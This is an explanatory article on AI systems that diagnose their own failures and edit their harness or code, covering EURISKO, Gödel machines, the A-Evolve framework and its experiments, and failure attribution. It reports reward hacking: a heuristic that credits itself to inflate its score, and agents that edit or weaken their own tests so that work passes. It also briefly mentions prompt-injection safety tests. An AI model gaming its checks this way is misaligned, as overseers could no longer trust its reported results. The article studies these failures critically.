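# How AI systems diagnose their own failures and edit themselves

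## What does it mean for an AI system to modify itself toward a goal?

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to its own instructions, tools, memory, program code or learned parameters, and then keeps running with them. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and the first programs to do this effectively appeared around 1980. It became widely practical only with large language models (the programs behind today's chatbots), which can read and rewrite the software around them.

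A coding agent is a language model that fixes bugs by reading files, running tests and editing code. If its only editing tool rewrites the whole file, then to change one line in a 2,000-line file, the model has to reproduce the other 1,999. Occasionally it drops one, so it fixes the bug but breaks something else, and the tests fail.

People describe several different responses to this failure as the system "learning from its mistake". The agent could try again, which may well work, but nothing carries over to later tasks, and the next long file causes the same problem. The agent could save a note for later tasks, such as "after editing a long file, compare it with the old version". The note lasts and changes the system in a small way, but the faulty tool stays in place, and the note helps only if the model finds it and acts on it. The company's engineers could spot the pattern, collect examples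 of careful edits and train a new version of the model on them. That change goes deeper, but the engineers chose it. Or the agent could read the records of its failures, conclude that the tool causes them, write a new tool that replaces only a specified passage, test it and install it permanently. This last case is self-modification in the full sense, because the change outlasts the task and the system chose it.

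### The parts that can change

The model at the centre of such an agent is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. By itself, it keeps nothing from one use to the next. The software around the model, called the harness (or sometimes the scaffold), makes it an agent. The harness supplies a prompt, which gives the model standing instructions at the start of each task. It also provides tools, which are programs the model can call, and a memory, which stores notes for later tasks. Control code sets the order of steps and determines which actions need permission. An evaluator, which can be a suite of software tests, a human reviewer or another model, then judges the work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, which lets engineers compare versions of an agent.

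Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write an agent's configuration at time t as a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights and Σ for the harness, which consists of the prompt, memory, tools and control logic. X stands for the temporary state of the current task, such as half-finished plans and recent tool output, which the agent normally discards when the task ends. A retry changes only X, while the new editing tool changes Σ.

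An update operator U then produces the next configuration:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁…Aₜ, E(πₜ; Σₜ, Cₜ))

The weights and harness together determine πₜ, the agent's way of choosing actions. The procedure E runs the agent on a set of tasks Cₜ and produces a signal, which may be a trace (the record of messages, tool calls and errors), a critique, a test result or a proposed edit. U turns that signal into a lasting change. Σ appears again inside E because the agent may inspect its own harness directly, for example by reading the editing tool's source code as well as observing the damage the tool causes. U receives the whole history of configurations, so it can go back to an earlier one.

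The definition is broad enough to cover both an agent that rewrites its own files and one whose attempts at tasks become training data for a standard learning algorithm that adjusts the agent's weights. The second case differs little from ordinary training, because the agent supplies the experience but an algorithm that engineers selected determines how the weights change. Systems vary in how much of the modification they choose themselves.

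Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slow and expensive, with stable effects across everything the agent does. They describe harness edits as faster and easier to reverse. A harness edit also leaves text or code that a person can read. It can change which actions the agent can take, since a new tool can allow things that no amount of practice with the old one would have.

A system can modify itself toward a goal without getting better at improving itself. Recursive self-improvement is a stronger property that requires the editing procedure itself to improve. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen and colleagues (2026) caution that repeated optimization does not establish this property. They conclude from the evidence that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce the next ones, but that no study has yet established unrestricted or reliably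 accelerating self-improvement.

### What makes an edit goal-directed

The coding agent might have found its better tool by chance, by altering its own code at random, running every variant on a benchmark and keeping the highest scorer. No part of the system would need to represent what was wrong with the old tool. A goal-directed edit starts from a stated reason to expect improvement. For example, the agent might reason that long files lose lines because the tool rewrites everything, so a tool that changes only the named passage should lose fewer. That reasoning contains a diagnosis and an update objective, which is a statement of what the edit should achieve. A-Evolve, a framework from 2026, puts such an objective and a plan between the failure and the edit. "Goal-directed" describes how the system selected the edit and doesn't imply that the system has desires.

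Having a reason for a change narrows the search for improvements. Douglas Lenat's 1983 paper *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* describes a simulation of biological evolution that made almost no progress with random mutations but progressed rapidly once rules of thumb guided them. One rule made related traits change together, so that an animal with thicker fur also got more fat and smaller ears. Lenat compared large programs to structures in unstable equilibrium, because almost any random change to them produces an error.

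Stating reasons also lets people check them. If the traces show missing lines in only three of forty failures, the diagnosis is weak, however well the new tool scores. A gain after an edit does not confirm the diagnosis behind it, because a wrong diagnosis can still lead to a useful edit. While designing fleets for a war game, Lenat's program EURISKO found that ships with energy guns kept losing, and formed the rule that a weapon that cannot hit at all at one range is not worth carrying in large numbers. The guns were actually failing because nearly every ship by then had armour they could not pierce, but Lenat still thought the rule was good.

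People can also conflate three separate things when they talk about "the goal" of a self-edit. The task's goal is to repair this particular bug. The edit's objective is narrower and more technical, which is to change one passage without disturbing the rest of the file. The designers' overall goal is working software, produced at a sensible cost by an agent that respects its permissions, and they have probably written down only part of that goal.

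A change can easily meet one of these goals and fail another. The new tool could meet its objective perfectly without increasing the number of repaired bugs, because most of the failures had some other cause. It could also increase that number but go against the designers' wishes, for example by overwriting files without the confirmation that the old tool required. An agent that edits the tests instead of the code gets a passing score without repairing anything. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the designers meant it to measure.

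### From Good's argument to EURISKO

The argument that still frames the subject came from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Ren and colleagues point out that he gave no algorithm. He also assumed a machine that already surpasses every human designer, so his argument doesn't address what a weaker machine would gain by editing itself.

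EURISKO, which Lenat began in 1976, was an early practical attempt to answer this question. It grew out of AM, a program that invented mathematical concepts by following heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if a concept has few examples, try a more general version". *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account from the time, reports that the share of AM's concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to under 10% as the program moved from sets into number theory, where its heuristics no longer fitted. Lenat's remedy was to store heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on, so that a heuristic could operate on other heuristics or on itself.

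Lenat himself said the results were terrible for years. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, a condition and an action, some of them over a page long, and edits to blocks of that size nearly always ruined them. The results improved when Lenat broke the blocks into many small labelled slots, each with a known purpose, which shrank the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. The editing operations had hardly changed, but a small edit to one of these shorter pieces usually left it meaningful.

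One episode in EURISKO looks much like the modern cycle of failure, diagnosis and repair. A heuristic labelled H12 had worked well many times, so another heuristic prompted EURISKO to generalize it, which it did by replacing an AND in H12's condition with an OR. The new version registered as potentially relevant far more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it, then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including "never replace AND by OR" in a heuristic's condition and a much broader ban on changing the main connective in any slot. Because most of these rules were likely to be wrong or too extreme, the program gave each only some chance of being obeyed and recorded how it performed. One rule survived as written, and another survived in altered form.

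EURISKO gave every heuristic a numerical worth, and a rule labelled H59 quickly climbed to 999, almost the maximum. Lenat watched it closely and found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson wrote that the rule "had learned how to cheat". Because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, he finally set aside a small body of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

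EURISKO's fleets won the American championship of the war game Traveller in 1981 and again, under changed rules, in 1982, largely by exploiting loopholes. In the game, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100 and the ship could keep fighting at full strength. The loopholes were a success for Lenat, who wanted to win a tournament, but the organisers had wanted plausible naval design and rewrote the rules.

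Lenat also helped EURISKO win. The program ran for about 1,300 hours of computer time, and about every 12 hours Lenat went through the results, removing heuristics that seemed invalid and rewarding those that seemed good. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%. That is one participant's estimate, but his nightly corrections show that EURISKO lacked a dependable way to judge its own edits.

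### Undoing what did not pay off

The success-story algorithm, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed from 1994, replaces the human pruner with arithmetic. Schmidhuber, in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, states the principle: the agent stands ready, throughout its life, to undo any self-modification if its reward per unit of time has not risen since. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be checkpoints that the system records before successive modifications. In the notation of Schmidhuber (2017), the surviving modifications must satisfy

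R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v₁)]/(t − v₁) < [R(t) − R(v₂)]/(t − v₂) < …

The average reward since each checkpoint must exceed the average since the previous one. Suppose an agent has collected 100 units of reward in 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.10. It changed itself at step 400, when it had 28 units, and has since earned 72 in 600 steps, a rate of 0.12, so the algorithm keeps that change. It changed itself again at step 800, when it had 80 units, and has since earned 20 in 200 steps. That rate is 0.10, which is below 0.12, so the algorithm undoes the second change. Because the measurement for each modification always runs up to the present, its reward rate also reflects the later modifications it made possible.

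In a 1997 experiment, two agents learned to cope with a world of two doors and two keys solely by modifying themselves, and cut the steps per trial from 300,000 to 5,000. The method keeps any change that is followed by higher rewards, whether the change was random or considered. It also evaluates changes from a single history, so a useless change made just before the tasks happened to get easier would look like a success.

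### Proof, and why testing replaced it

In a later proposal, *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a program that runs two processes side by side. One interacts with the environment, and the other searches for a possible rewrite of the program together with a proof that making it now would bring higher utility than leaving the program as it is. Utility here typically means the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function. The machine rewrites itself only when the search finds a valid proof, and the rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

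The proof has to show that rewriting now is better than "leaving the program as it is", because an unchanged program would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later. From this Schmidhuber derives a theorem that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its utility function and axioms, provided the axioms are consistent. The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is provably better by the standard of the old one, which rules out a switch to a bogus function that would give huge rewards. The rest of the software has no such protection, so if repeating a single action forever maximizes reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and just repeat that action.

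No one has built a full Gödel machine, and one reason may be a limit on what it can prove. Kurt Gödel, for whom the machine is named, showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. The machine will therefore be unable to prove that some useful rewrites are useful, and it must ignore them. Schmidhuber replies that humans can do no better when no proof exists. He seems right that humans couldn't prove these rewrites useful either, but engineers rarely require proof and would install the better editing tool after trying it on fifty bugs.

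The practical obstacles are worse. Proving that the new tool raises the coding agent's expected success would require axioms that capture how a model with billions of weights responds to the tool and what sort of bugs people will bring to the agent, and nobody has such axioms. Searching for proofs also takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short proof-generating programs and divides its time among them according to a prior probability, so the time it needs is multiplied by one over the probability of the program that works. With ten equally likely instructions, a program 20 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which makes the factor 10²⁰. Theorists can disregard this factor because it is constant, but a real machine would incur the delay at least once before any speed-up it finds can help.

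Schmidhuber replies that many proofs should be easy because the machine only has to show which option is better, without computing how good either is. For instance, doubling the speed of a subroutine is almost certainly worth the brief time the change takes. This works when the benefit follows from the code, but it helps little with most edits to modern agents, whose value depends on how a language model will behave afterwards.

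Recent systems no longer require a proof. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which presents a coding agent that rewrites its own code, calls the proof requirement impractical and accepts experimental evidence instead. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says the idea first became feasible with powerful language-model agents. Earlier systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights, whereas a language model can propose changes in ordinary words and working code, and far fewer of its proposals are nonsense. Experiments give a weaker guarantee, however. A proof would have covered every later consequence that the axioms describe, while a benchmark result covers only the tasks in the benchmark and partly reflects luck. An edit can also raise the benchmark score directly, as H59 raised its own.

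## How does a failure become an update objective and an edit plan?

A benchmark can only test an edit that already exists, so the system first needs a way to turn a record of failure into a change worth testing. *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, February 2026) explicitly proposes one. This position paper argues for a direction of research on large language models (LLMs) and supports the argument with a small set of experiments.

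Training data covers a finite number of cases and stops at some date, while the software around an agent in use keeps changing. Developers can already adapt a system after release by training it further on recent data or giving it a memory of past attempts. Lin and colleagues object that these methods follow a fixed rule. A rule that adds every failed attempt to memory, for example, does the same thing whether the cause was a broken tool, a missing fact or a momentary network fault. They would replace the rule with an agent, the evolver, which studies the failures of the solver, the agent that does the ordinary work, and decides how to respond. The two can run on different models, in which case the system modifies itself even though no single model does.

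Three principles determine what the evolver changes, when and how. Under the goal-oriented principle, it looks for the cause of a failure and edits the component responsible. Under the autonomy principle, it follows no fixed schedule and may conclude that a failure was a temporary fault that needs no edit. Under the compositional principle, separate functions handle diagnosis, planning, editing and checking, and they produce self-contained pieces, such as tools and tests, instead of an ever longer text.

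### The four functions

A-Evolve is the framework that Lin and colleagues build on these principles. Let Σ stand for the part of the harness that the evolver may edit, V for the tests stored within it, and Obs for all the traces so far. One round of evolution then has four steps:

g = Diagnose(Obs, Σ)

p = Plan(g, Σ)

Δ = Update(p, Σ)

c = Verify(Δ, V)

Diagnose searches the traces for a failure the system can address, works out the cause, and returns the update objective g. *A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (Tao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader notion of an objective, which pairs an ability with a direction, as in "improve reasoning accuracy", and need not identify a failure.

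Plan turns g into an edit plan p, which lists the items to change, an operation for each, and any constraints on the order. An operation can add a new item, or patch, refactor (reorganise) or prune (remove) an existing one. Update carries out the plan by writing the code and text that make up the candidate change Δ, which comes with tests and a record of where each part came from. Verify runs the stored tests and returns c. The system adopts the change if c is 1 and stays as it was if c is 0.

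Only Diagnose receives the traces, so the planner gets all its information about the failure from the objective g. A vague or mistaken objective is therefore hard to correct in later steps. Verify doesn't receive g. A decision to commit means that the change passed the stored tests. This shows that the change met its objective only if one of those tests captures the objective, so much depends on the tests that Update writes.

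The editable part of the harness consists of three stores, which Lin and colleagues call registries. The knowledge registry holds descriptions of data formats, workflows and worked examples. The tool registry holds the solver's tools, each with a definition of its inputs and outputs. The validation registry holds tests and, optionally, points where a person must review a change. The paper's general definition also allows edits to the model's weights, but the four functions read and write only the harness.

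The solver can read the registries while it works but can't change them, which keeps its behaviour reproducible. The evolver runs separately, with its own computing budget, once enough evidence has accumulated. It is allowed to edit the tests as well as the tools, and sometimes it has to, because a test that expects an old data format will reject a correct tool for the new one. But this also lets the evolver weaken the tests that check its own work. Human review is optional in the paper, and the public software package, A-Evolve, is advertised as working "with zero human intervention".

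### A latency report that stops working

Lin and colleagues illustrate the process with a hypothetical agent at a cloud computing company. Each day the agent reads raw server logs and reports the p95 latency of each service, the time within which 95% of requests finish. Then an update to the logging software renames a field and moves it inside another, and the next day's report fails. The paper leaves most of the details open, so suppose that a log line used to contain a field `latency_ms` with the value 182, and that the same number now appears as `duration` inside a field called `timing`.

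The evolver collects the failed traces and finds the same missing-field error in all of them, starting on the day of the update. It runs the old parser (the tool that extracts values from log lines) on one of the new lines and reproduces the error. It concludes that the stored description of the log format is out of date, and sets the objective of computing p95 latency correctly from both old and new logs. An objective of "stop the error" would have been worse, because a parser could meet it by skipping every line it couldn't read.

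The evolver plans to add a description of the new format to the knowledge registry, patch the parser to recognise both formats, and add a regression test, which checks that later edits don't break what now works. The description comes first because the parser refers to it. The evolver prunes nothing, since the company still has old logs. Update then writes all three pieces. The test might contain 100 requests lasting 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 milliseconds, once in each format, and require an answer of 95 milliseconds both times. If the new test and all the older ones pass, the system installs the change, and the next report calls the repaired parser.

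A mistaken diagnosis could go undetected through all of these steps. Suppose the logging update had also changed the unit of latency from milliseconds to seconds. An evolver that missed the change would make the same mistake in both the parser and its test, so the test would pass and the company would see latencies a thousand times too small.

Retraining the model to handle a renamed field would take a lot of compute and could cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses older abilities while learning something new. Saving a record of the failure takes much less compute, but it leaves the old parser in place, so the solver has to write the parsing code again for every report and could make a mistake each time.

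Lin and colleagues compare their method, A-Evolve, with a memory full of raw traces, which is a little unfair to notes. A one-line note stating where the field has moved would count as a legitimate knowledge edit in A-Evolve, and a strong model might need nothing more. A-Evolve adds the investigation that leads to the right line and a test that can catch the next mistake.

### What the experiments show

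The actual experiments used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Spotify, Venmo and Gmail. The agent handles requests by writing code that calls the apps, and automatic tests check the outcome. The evolver learned from 50 tasks, and Lin and colleagues then scored the solver on 50 others that the evolver had never seen. They compared A-Evolve with an unmodified solver and two simpler methods under the same computing limits. APE tries different wordings of the prompt and keeps the one that scores best, while AWM extracts reusable workflows from past attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks each solver fully completed.

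| Solver | Unmodified | APE | AWM | A-Evolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 30 | 46 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 | 44 | 50 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 52 | 52 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 82 | 84 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86 | 80 | 88 | 90 |

A-Evolve scores highest in every row, but each of the 50 tasks is worth two points, so its lead over AWM with Sonnet 4.5 is a single task. The paper gives no error estimates, and a score near 86% has a standard error of about 5 points from the choice of tasks alone.

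Repeating the whole process adds further variation. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,030 separate runs of seven methods for evolving agents, on four benchmarks that did not include AppWorld. For a single run scored once, the typical standard deviation was between 1.7 and 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark. The small leads in the table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. The leads over AWM of 18 points with Haiku 4.5 and 30 points with Gemini 3 Flash are too large to dismiss for this reason.

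The traces suggest that a good part of those gains came from fixing one recurring error. In 18 of 20 training tasks, the evolver found "401" errors, which mean that an app rejected a request for lack of a valid login. It concluded that the solver logged in correctly but left its access token (a temporary pass) out of later requests. The resulting plan had four parts: a tool for looking up what each app requires in a request, a tool for storing tokens, a written procedure telling the solver to use the lookup tool, and another for logging in. The lookup tool had to exist before the procedure that mentioned it.

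When Lin and colleagues removed the planning function, the evolver reached a similar diagnosis but wrote procedures for tools that did not yet exist, or guessed incorrectly how to call them. That run produced some loose notes but no working tools or structured procedures.

Because this fault is so common, a single instruction, such as "always include the access token", might have brought most of the benefit. On other benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues took cases with a reported gain of more than 3 points and added one sentence to the original agent. The sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain, usually by exploiting a quirk of the scoring. Remembering a login token is a real skill rather than a trick, but Lin and colleagues did not run the same comparison, which would show how much the rest of A-Evolve's machinery contributes.

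Removing any one function lowered the scores, though even the reduced versions beat the unmodified solver. Without diagnosis, the evolver tended to hide symptoms, for example by adding code that caught a crash but left the faulty parser in place. Removing Verify did the most harm, because broken tools then entered the system and the solver wasted steps on them.

However, the Verify function in these experiments was much weaker than the one in the latency example. According to the paper's appendix, it checked that new code had valid syntax, that files had the right format and that tools ran safely in isolation. None of these checks shows that an edit fixes the failure that prompted it, or that the solver can still do what it did before. The main text nevertheless describes the accepted edits as having passed regression checks.

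The experiments also don't test the problem that motivates the paper. AppWorld's apps do not change between training and testing, so the agent never faces a change like the renamed field. AppWorld has a harder set of tasks with apps that appear only at test time, but Lin and colleagues took their tasks from the normal set. They also measured only task success, so we don't know whether the edited agent still respected its designers' other wishes.

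### Does more computing power bring better edits?

Lin and colleagues go on to propose an "evolution-scaling hypothesis", by analogy with the finding that models improve predictably as developers spend more computing power on training. Let P\*(C) be the best average performance that any method of evolution can reach from a given starting system, at a cost of at most C, while the solver's own computing budget stays fixed. The hypothesis is that P\* always rises with C:

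if C₁ < C₂, then P\*(C₁) < P\*(C₂)

Part of this is true by definition. P\* can never fall as the budget grows, because any method that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. The substantive claim is that P\* never levels off, but even a sequence such as 80, 80.1, 80.11 satisfies it, though the later gains have little value. A plateau in an actual system also cannot refute the hypothesis, because P\* refers to the best possible method, and a better method than the system's might exist.

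The experiments test the more practical claim that A-Evolve itself improves with a larger budget. With Haiku 4.5 as solver, Lin and colleagues increased the number of evolution steps from 1 to 12, and A-Evolve's scores kept rising while AWM's soon levelled off. But each step also gave the evolver ten more attempts to study, so the design does not separate the effect of more computation from that of more evidence.

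Larger evolvers did better in a comparison of three sizes. Over 50 training tasks, Sonnet 4.5 made 21 proposals and added four tools, with two verification failures that it repaired. Haiku 4.5 made 25 proposals but had eight failures and added one tool.

Three months later, *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier study, found little benefit from a stronger evolver. It tested seven models as evolvers on three benchmarks, and the average gains from the best and worst never differed by more than 3.1 points. On one benchmark, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the far more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Lin, Wu and colleagues advise developers to spend their money on the solver instead.

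The two results may be compatible. In the later study, the evolver could change written procedures and, on one benchmark, prompts and memories, but not tools. Haiku 4.5's trouble in the earlier study was largely with its tools' code, and useful written procedures may be easier to produce than working programs. Neither study tests this explanation.

Longer runs have often brought diminishing returns. *StudyBench* (2026) followed five self-improvement methods on one small model, using from 8 to 614 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that run such models. All five ended in a noisy plateau or a decline, and the method that used the most GPU time did not reach the highest plateau. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) reports that methods with a fixed procedure also plateaued when speeding up low-level code. A system called AEvo, in which a supervising agent could revise the procedure, made new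 gains after such plateaus. These findings support the complaint about fixed rules more than the idea that using more compute is enough.

The hypothesis counts the computing power used for analysis, candidate edits and checking as one total, but how the extra power is divided among them also matters. Generating more candidates helps little if the system can't identify the good ones, and Zeng and colleagues found that common ways of choosing between two candidates picked the better one only about half the time.

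Lin and colleagues answer three objections to their programme. One is that a model could think for longer about each task instead. They reply that this suits new problems but wastes effort on recurring ones, which seems right as long as failures do recur. An edit is worthwhile once it saves more effort on later tasks than it took to make. On one AppWorld task, the evolved agent needed 8 steps where the AWM agent needed 29. If the evolution had taken as much effort as 2,100 steps, the agent would have to complete 100 such tasks, saving 21 steps on each, to make up for it.

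Whether an evolver costs too much depends on the same calculation, but the paper does not report the totals it requires. Lin and colleagues answer that cheaper methods level off while A-Evolve keeps improving, a claim that relies on the 12-step experiment. The remaining objection is that systems should learn by updating their weights. They reply that weight updates are harder to inspect and risk making the system forget what it has learned. Both points are reasonable, but their comparison did not include a weight-updating method.

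### Goal-driven learning and Meta-AQUA

The idea that a program should derive explicit goals for its own learning is more than thirty years old, although Lin and colleagues do not cite the earlier work. *A Framework for Goal-Driven Learning* (Ram and Leake, 1994) describes a learner that decides when, what and how to learn by reasoning about the information it needs. A-Evolve's three principles address the same three questions. In Ram and Leake's framework, a learning goal combines a description of what the learner needs to know with a record of the task that needs it. The record lets the learner set the goal aside and return to it when the missing information turns up. A-Evolve does not require its objectives to have this structure.

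In the preface to Ram and Leake's 1995 collection *Goal-Driven Learning*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gives the example of a chess player who has just lost a queen. A program that looks only for statistical patterns would need hundreds or thousands of losses to learn which features of the board matter. A person can often learn this from a few, by noticing that a knight was attacking the king and queen at once and ignoring the irrelevant pawns.

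Michael Cox and Ashwin Ram put the idea into practice in a program called Meta-AQUA. *Multistrategy Learning with Introspective Meta-Explanations* (Cox and Ram, 1992) is an early paper on the approach, and *Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) gives a full account with experiments. Meta-AQUA read simple computer-generated stories and tried to explain the events in them. It started with the rule that dogs bark only at living things, when the dogs feel threatened. In one story, a police dog barks at a vase, and an officer takes marijuana from the vase and arrests a man. Meta-AQUA's initial explanation was that the vase had somehow threatened the dog. It turns out later in the story that the dog barked because it had detected the drug.

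This contradiction triggered learning. Meta-AQUA compared a stored trace of its reasoning with a library, written by the researchers, of common reasoning failures. The matching pattern identified three faults: its definition of barking was too narrow, it had not encountered the drug-detection explanation before, and it had applied the threat explanation where it did not belong. From these faults it derived two learning goals, which were to reconcile its definition of barking with what happened at the vase and to learn when each explanation applies.

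Meta-AQUA then treated learning as a planning problem. It had several learning algorithms, and the researchers had specified what each one required and what it changed. A general-purpose planner, of the kind that works out how to stack blocks, arranged them into four steps:

1. Widen the definition of barking, so that dogs can bark at any physical object.
2. Turn the explanation about this dog into a general one.
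3. File the new explanation in memory.
4. Refile both explanations so that each comes up in the right situations.

The definition had to change first because the later steps used it. Explanations filed under the old definition would have been in the wrong place. Afterwards, when a police dog in another story barked at a refrigerator, Meta-AQUA predicted that the officer would find something illegal inside.

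Meta-AQUA could also revise a learning goal. When a dog barked at a rug, the system failed to recall its new explanation, which it had stored under containers. Its first goal was to learn the explanation again, but it found the explanation already in memory and changed the goal to reorganising its memory. It then moved the explanation to hiding places, a category that includes both vases and rugs.

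Cox and Ram tested three versions of the program on 166 stories, divided into six runs. One version used learning goals and planning. Another made the same diagnoses but ran the matching learning algorithms in random order, without goals, and a third learned nothing. Each unusual event was worth up to three points: one for asking a question about it, one for giving any answer, and one if the researchers judged the answer correct. The average total per run was 93.7 with goals and planning, 76.0 with random order, and 46.7 without learning.

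In one run, the random-order version tried to learn 26 times and gave 7 correct answers, while the planning version tried 8 times and gave 25 correct answers. On one story in that run, the random-order version scored below the version that learned nothing, because badly ordered steps interfered with one another. Cox and Ram conclude that a system with several interacting algorithms needs explicit learning goals to learn effectively. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, since the random-order version lacked both the goals and the planned order. A program with a sensible fixed order and no explicit goals might have done as well.

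Meta-AQUA and A-Evolve both keep a trace, look for a cause, state what should change and plan the order of the changes. They differ most in what they can diagnose and edit. Meta-AQUA could recognise only the failures in its library, and in the experiments these all concerned knowledge that was missing, wrong or badly filed. A-Evolve's language model can suggest almost any cause, including one that does not exist. Meta-AQUA reorganised its knowledge with ready-made algorithms, whereas A-Evolve can write new tools. But Meta-AQUA's planner had exact descriptions of each step and could work out which orders would cause conflicts, while A-Evolve's planner has to rely on the model's judgement.

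A-Evolve also has a function for checking an edit before keeping it. Cox and Ram list "Evaluate Learning" as the last step of their algorithm and mark it "not implemented", so Meta-AQUA kept whatever it learned. *Goal-directed Metacontrol for Integrated Procedure Learning* describes POIROT, a later system for medical logistics that combined learning goals with separate modules for validating knowledge.

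Meta-AQUA had a large advantage over any deployed agent because its stories eventually stated the right explanation. When it diagnosed a failure, it already had the correct answer and only had to work out why it had missed it. The latency agent gets only an error message, and it may not get one if the units have changed.

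## How reliably can a system find the cause of its own failure?

An ordinary program usually stops with an error message near the line that went wrong. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an agent built on a language model can fail silently and carry on to a wrong answer. The evolver then has to search a trace of dozens or even hundreds of steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that one early decision may have introduced the fatal error. The trace will often contain harmless mistakes as well, so the evolver has to work out which mistake caused the failure.

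Even an explicit error message can leave the cause of a failure unclear. Suppose an agent fails to produce a sales report because its database query times out. The database may have been overloaded for a minute, or the agent may have requested ten years of records when it needed one month. The harness may allow too little time for such queries. Or the agent may have misread the request twenty steps earlier and chosen the wrong table, and the huge query followed reasonably from that mistake. The trace ends with the same message in every case, but a longer time limit would not correct the report if the agent is reading the wrong table.

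### Testing a cause by changing it

Researchers call this problem failure attribution. They commonly define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction alone would turn the failure into a success. One can therefore test a suspected cause by correcting that step, letting the agent continue from there, and seeing whether it still fails.

Because agents behave partly at random, one successful rerun proves little. The quantity of interest is a difference between two probabilities:

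effect = P(success | step changed) − P(success | step unchanged)

Suppose we restart the sales agent just before the query, and it succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts with nothing changed and in 17 of 20 with a narrower query. The estimated effect is an increase of 55 percentage points, from 30% to 85%, which is strong evidence that the size of the query matters. With only one rerun, a useless change would appear to work 30% of the time.

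Under this definition, a run with two errors that are each fatal has no decisive error, because correcting either one leaves the other. In other runs, any of several corrections would work. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have more than one plausible cause, and that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks largely because of the benchmarks' limitations. Having several plausible causes need not matter much for a self-modifying system, since it only has to find one correction that works.

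In practice, many diagnoses are made by a person or a model who reads the finished trace and names a cause, without a rerun. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a reader cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanies failure. One of their examples is MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Its 14 failure modes cover problems such as poor coordination between agents and inadequate checking of results. Cemri and colleagues derived the modes from 150 traces, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* puts the collection at more than 1,600. But Cemri and colleagues found that checking failures are also frequent in successful runs, so finding one in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure. Their changes to the design of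 whole systems brought gains of 9.4% and 15.6%. These gains are good evidence that design matters, but they don't confirm the label on any particular trace.

Counting errors over many traces can mislead in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a set of safety tests in which harmful instructions reach an agent through channels such as online service replies or local files. Service replies carried the instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they were also the channel in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. After adjusting for the type of attack, the researchers could not establish a difference between service replies and other channels in either direction. An evolver that counts errors in failed traces likewise needs to check how often the same errors appear in successful ones.

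Rerunning is also difficult because the system must restore the agent and its surroundings exactly as they were. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Five restored copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed these differences. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run. The final scores never differed, and the experiment didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how often such an error would spoil a real diagnosis.

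A rerun can also start from a corrected message history while the environment is still damaged. If an agent deleted a file at step 10, removing the deletion from its message history does not bring the file back, so the test has to start before step 10 or restore the file. Often neither is possible with a robot. Zhou, Yang and colleagues note in *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) that physical resets are expensive, some actions cannot be undone, and a robot's sensors record only part of what happened.

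### How often models find the error

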